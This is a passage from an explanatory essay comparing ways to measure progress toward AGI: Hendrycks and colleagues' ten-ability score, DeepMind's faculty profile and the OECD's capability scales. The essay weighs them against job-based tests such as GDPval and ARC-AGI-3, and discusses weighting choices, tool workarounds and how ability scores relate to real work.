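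Aguilera Briones warns that whoever picks the tasks can shape the verdict, especially if they pick after seeing what a system can do. The tester should therefore publish the sampling rule before testing begins, and apply any change only to later results.

Morris and colleagues also suggest when to stop testing. A tester can show that a system falls short by finding things people can typically do and it can't. If the system passes the great majority of tasks, including new ones that testers keep adding, Morris and colleagues would treat it as general for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would probably be too unusual to matter. That is reasonable only if the new tasks cover all areas of human life. A tester who added only office tasks in early 2026 would have seen scores improve steadily without learning that the same generation of models did very badly at a third of the games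 people play on their phones.

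## Testing abilities directly instead of through jobs

A tester could check whether a machine remembers what people tell it by telling it something and asking about it a week later. This would be quicker than giving the machine a job that requires such memory. Psychologists already test people's memory in much this way, and several groups now propose measuring AI with a list of such tests instead of a list of jobs. The tester then has to choose which abilities to test, and this raises many of the same problems as choosing jobs.

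### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. The paper adapts its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well.

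The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
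| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower parts with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) 2, planning 1, and adaptation (discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each guess) 1. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation.

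The definition describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, though two graders may get different totals.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, so both scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two scores.

The test compares a machine with one educated person instead of a whole workforce, but that standard is higher than it sounds. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to a calculus problem, and many good lawyers would miss all three. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree.

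They deliberately leave out physical skills, such as movement and touch, and specialized know-how learned for particular jobs. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. In their view, earning money is poor evidence of general intelligence, since the iPhone can bring in billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for AI that makes human labor economically obsolete, including physical work.

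### DeepMind's profile of ten abilities

Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. In it, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Their list has ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

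Social understanding is much more prominent in DeepMind's list than in the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2 points out of 100, compared with 10 for mathematics, and count a few other social abilities under general knowledge and vision. DeepMind includes social cognition among its ten faculties, but not mathematics.

DeepMind proposes to test a system in three steps:

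1. The system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that developers can't train on them, and vary in format and difficulty. An outside party checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample matches the population's demographics, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education.
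3. For each faculty, the tester works out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score. If a system outperformed 90 percent of people at reasoning but only 10 percent at social cognition, an average would make it look ordinary, while the profile would show both figures.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. Few people would meet that second standard. If people's abilities on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a fairly strong link, only about one person in eleven would be.

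So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a profile of a real one since. At launch, half the abilities on the list lacked good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the blog post that launched the framework, announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The results were due on June 1.

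### When jobs and abilities disagree

GPT-5.5 shows that a model can do well at office work and badly on a test of ability. In spring 2026 it matched or beat experts on most of GDPval's tasks. At about the same time, it scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In that test's unfamiliar, video-game-like environments, the player has to explore, learn on the fly and set its own goals when the objective isn't clear (ARC Prize, 2026). *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) gives a human score of 100 percent.

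The two results are compatible because each GDPval task comes with a fully stated goal, while ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the goal themselves. GPT-5.5 could do much of an office's written work if someone else had already decided what needed to be done. Newer models may do better on ARC-AGI-3.

Conversely, a system that scores 100 percent on *A Definition of AGI* might do acceptable work in only 3 of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs, or 14 percent, if it were tested on them without training. The definition doesn't require a body, so the system may be unable to do any of the seven mostly manual jobs, or to lift a home health aide's patient. It may also not know the rules that a financial examiner enforces. The three jobs it might do acceptably on the first day are proofreader, meeting planner and, from a screen on the front desk, receptionist.

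A clever graduate would also fail at most of these jobs on the first morning. But the system's full marks for long-term memory mean that it can keep what it learns. After a year of training, it might manage all eight desk jobs plus reception and counseling, or 10 of the 22 jobs (45 percent). That improvement would come from experience rather than a change in its underlying abilities. Most of the remaining failures would be due to its lack of a body.

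### The OECD's attempt to join the two

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that has long tested students' and workers' skills, measures abilities and then connects them to jobs. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for starting with abilities. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks but relatively few basic abilities, and a single task usually needs several of them. Human abilities also change little over time, so scales based on them shouldn't go out of date the way a list of jobs does.

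More than 50 experts spent five years developing the scales, which cover nine abilities:

- vision
- handling objects
- robotic intelligence
- language
- social interaction
- creativity
- problem solving
- knowledge, learning and memory
- metacognition and critical thinking

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability. Experts estimate the level where no good test exists, as with much of creativity and social interaction.

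According to the OECD, the experts rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale in November 2024. Language models only just reached level 3 for language. The OECD explains that they had most of the abilities at that level but reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went. The OECD left "reasoning models," which work through a problem before answering, to the next edition, so these ratings describe AI from before GPT-5.

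| | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | A well-educated adult | A sample of adults with at least secondary education | Everything people can do with the ability |
| Physical skill | Left out | Motor control, as part of generation | Two of the nine scales |
| Result | One percentage | Ten percentages | Nine levels |
| AI rated so far | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Hypothetical systems | The best AI of late 2024 |

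The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But each rating describes the best AI of any kind, including robots and narrow programs. Nine separate systems could therefore meet the benchmark by each reaching level 5 on a different scale, just as 1,500 specialized programs could together pass an all-jobs test. The benchmark should also require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

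To connect abilities to jobs, experts judge what level of each ability an occupation in O*NET requires. OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher adapting lessons to students' different needs, which requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. The gap is the difference between the level a job requires and the level AI has reached.

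In May 2026 the OECD applied this method across the economy in *The OECD AI exposure measure*. Figures from about 900 occupations appear in Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, and a smaller number means that AI is closer to what the work requires:

| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
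| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry workers were at or near zero on the OECD's index. If AI gained one more level in its cognitive abilities, computing and business jobs would also come within AI's reach. The OECD stresses that the index measures potential exposure and doesn't predict automation or job losses, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

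The low figure for clerks is plausible, but the ranking oddly puts kitchen and restaurant work much closer to what AI can do than lawyers' work. GPT-5.5 did very well on GDPval, which includes lawyers' written work, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 failed one in four attempts to move a mug from a hook to a table.

If the index adds up the gaps, that may explain the ranking. Suppose a kitchen job is two levels beyond AI in handling objects and within its reach in everything else, for a total gap of 2. A lawyer's job is one level beyond AI in each of six abilities, for a total of 6. The AI could still draft a usable contract, but a robot that kept dropping plates would be useless in the kitchen. Publishing the largest single gap beside the total would make such cases visible.

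### Whether tests for people work on machines

Factor analysis of people's scores can't show whether abilities that go together in people also go together in machines. For example, a person who can repeat nine digits backward can probably also follow a complicated argument, but a calculator that can store nine digits can't follow even a simple one.

GPT-4's marks for reading and writing suggest that tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in a machine. It got full marks for writing but none for recognizing letters and decoding words, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, rather than letter by letter, so a low mark on a question about a missing letter is weak evidence about a model's literacy.

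Two tests of the same ability can also give very different results. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are both meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. GPT-5.5 scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test, which uses still visual puzzles, but under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A tester who used only one of them would have judged the model either excellent at this or barely able to do it.

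Developers can also train a model on questions much like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to guard against this, and DeepMind's private tasks offer stronger protection. The OECD has occasionally given AI the tests it designed for students and adults, but it considers human tests useful mainly as inspiration for new tests.

This objection is stronger against ability tests than against Nilsson's employment test. If a machine drafts a contract that a lawyer would sign, the client has a usable contract, however the machine produced it. But the answer to a memory question is useful only as evidence of what else the machine can remember.

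Tools make test results harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human sample the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds. They call them "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of general ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire conversation each time it answers, but this takes more and more computation and fails once a task has gone on for days or weeks.

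A longer test would settle many of these cases. If a system that rereads its notes still remembers a client's preferences after six months on the job, it matters little in practice that people remember them another way. But if it starts making mistakes in the third week, the workaround was hiding a weakness.

### Equal weights are also a choice

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Their figures show that different weights can change a model's score considerably. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all taught in school, so a tester could treat them as one ability. With the resulting eight abilities weighted equally, GPT-5's score falls from 57 percent to 47, and GPT-4's from 27 to 19. If a tester instead merged only the two kinds of long-term memory, GPT-5's score would rise to 61 percent.

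Adding the points together is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, this would mean scoring a system by its lowest ability, and GPT-5 would get zero because it has no long-term memory storage. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

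DeepMind's profile avoids weighting the ten faculties against one another, but someone still has to choose the faculties and decide how to combine the tasks within each one. If social cognition had twenty tasks about recognizing emotions and two about negotiating, a system could get a high percentage for that faculty and still be terrible at negotiating.

### From separate abilities to finished work

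A system might pass every ability test and still be unable to combine the abilities. Suppose a project has 30 steps, each step uses one ability, and the system scores 95 percent on the test of each ability. If it gets each step right at that same rate and never corrects its mistakes, it will finish only about 21 percent of such projects without an error.

DeepMind's two combined faculties partly deal with this, because a problem-solving task can require memory, planning and reasoning together. But using several abilities together for an hour is much easier than keeping a project going for a month while the client changes the brief.

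Burnell and colleagues reply that ability tests complement tests on real work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Tests on real work can guide decisions about where to use a system and help predict its economic effects. Ability tests can help explain why a system failed and what its developers should improve. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual work before using it.

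GPT-5's results support this reply. In October 2025 it completed 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index's projects, which gives a client good reason not to hire it but doesn't show a developer what to fix. In *A Definition of AGI*, published the same month, GPT-5 got full marks for writing and mathematics, half marks for visual perception and none for visual reasoning. The low visual scores fit the index's finding that agents often couldn't check their own visual work. The ability scores would also have been less useful alone, because someone who saw only those might have guessed from GPT-5's overall 57 percent that it could do a fair share of freelance work.

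One such match doesn't establish that ability scores predict job performance in general. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world tasks. They could do so by giving 20 systems both kinds of test. If the systems with the best social cognition scores also did best in blind trials as counselors, even after allowing for their language scores, the social test would be measuring something that counselors use. If language scores alone predicted the counseling results just as well, the social test might only be measuring how well a system reads the question.
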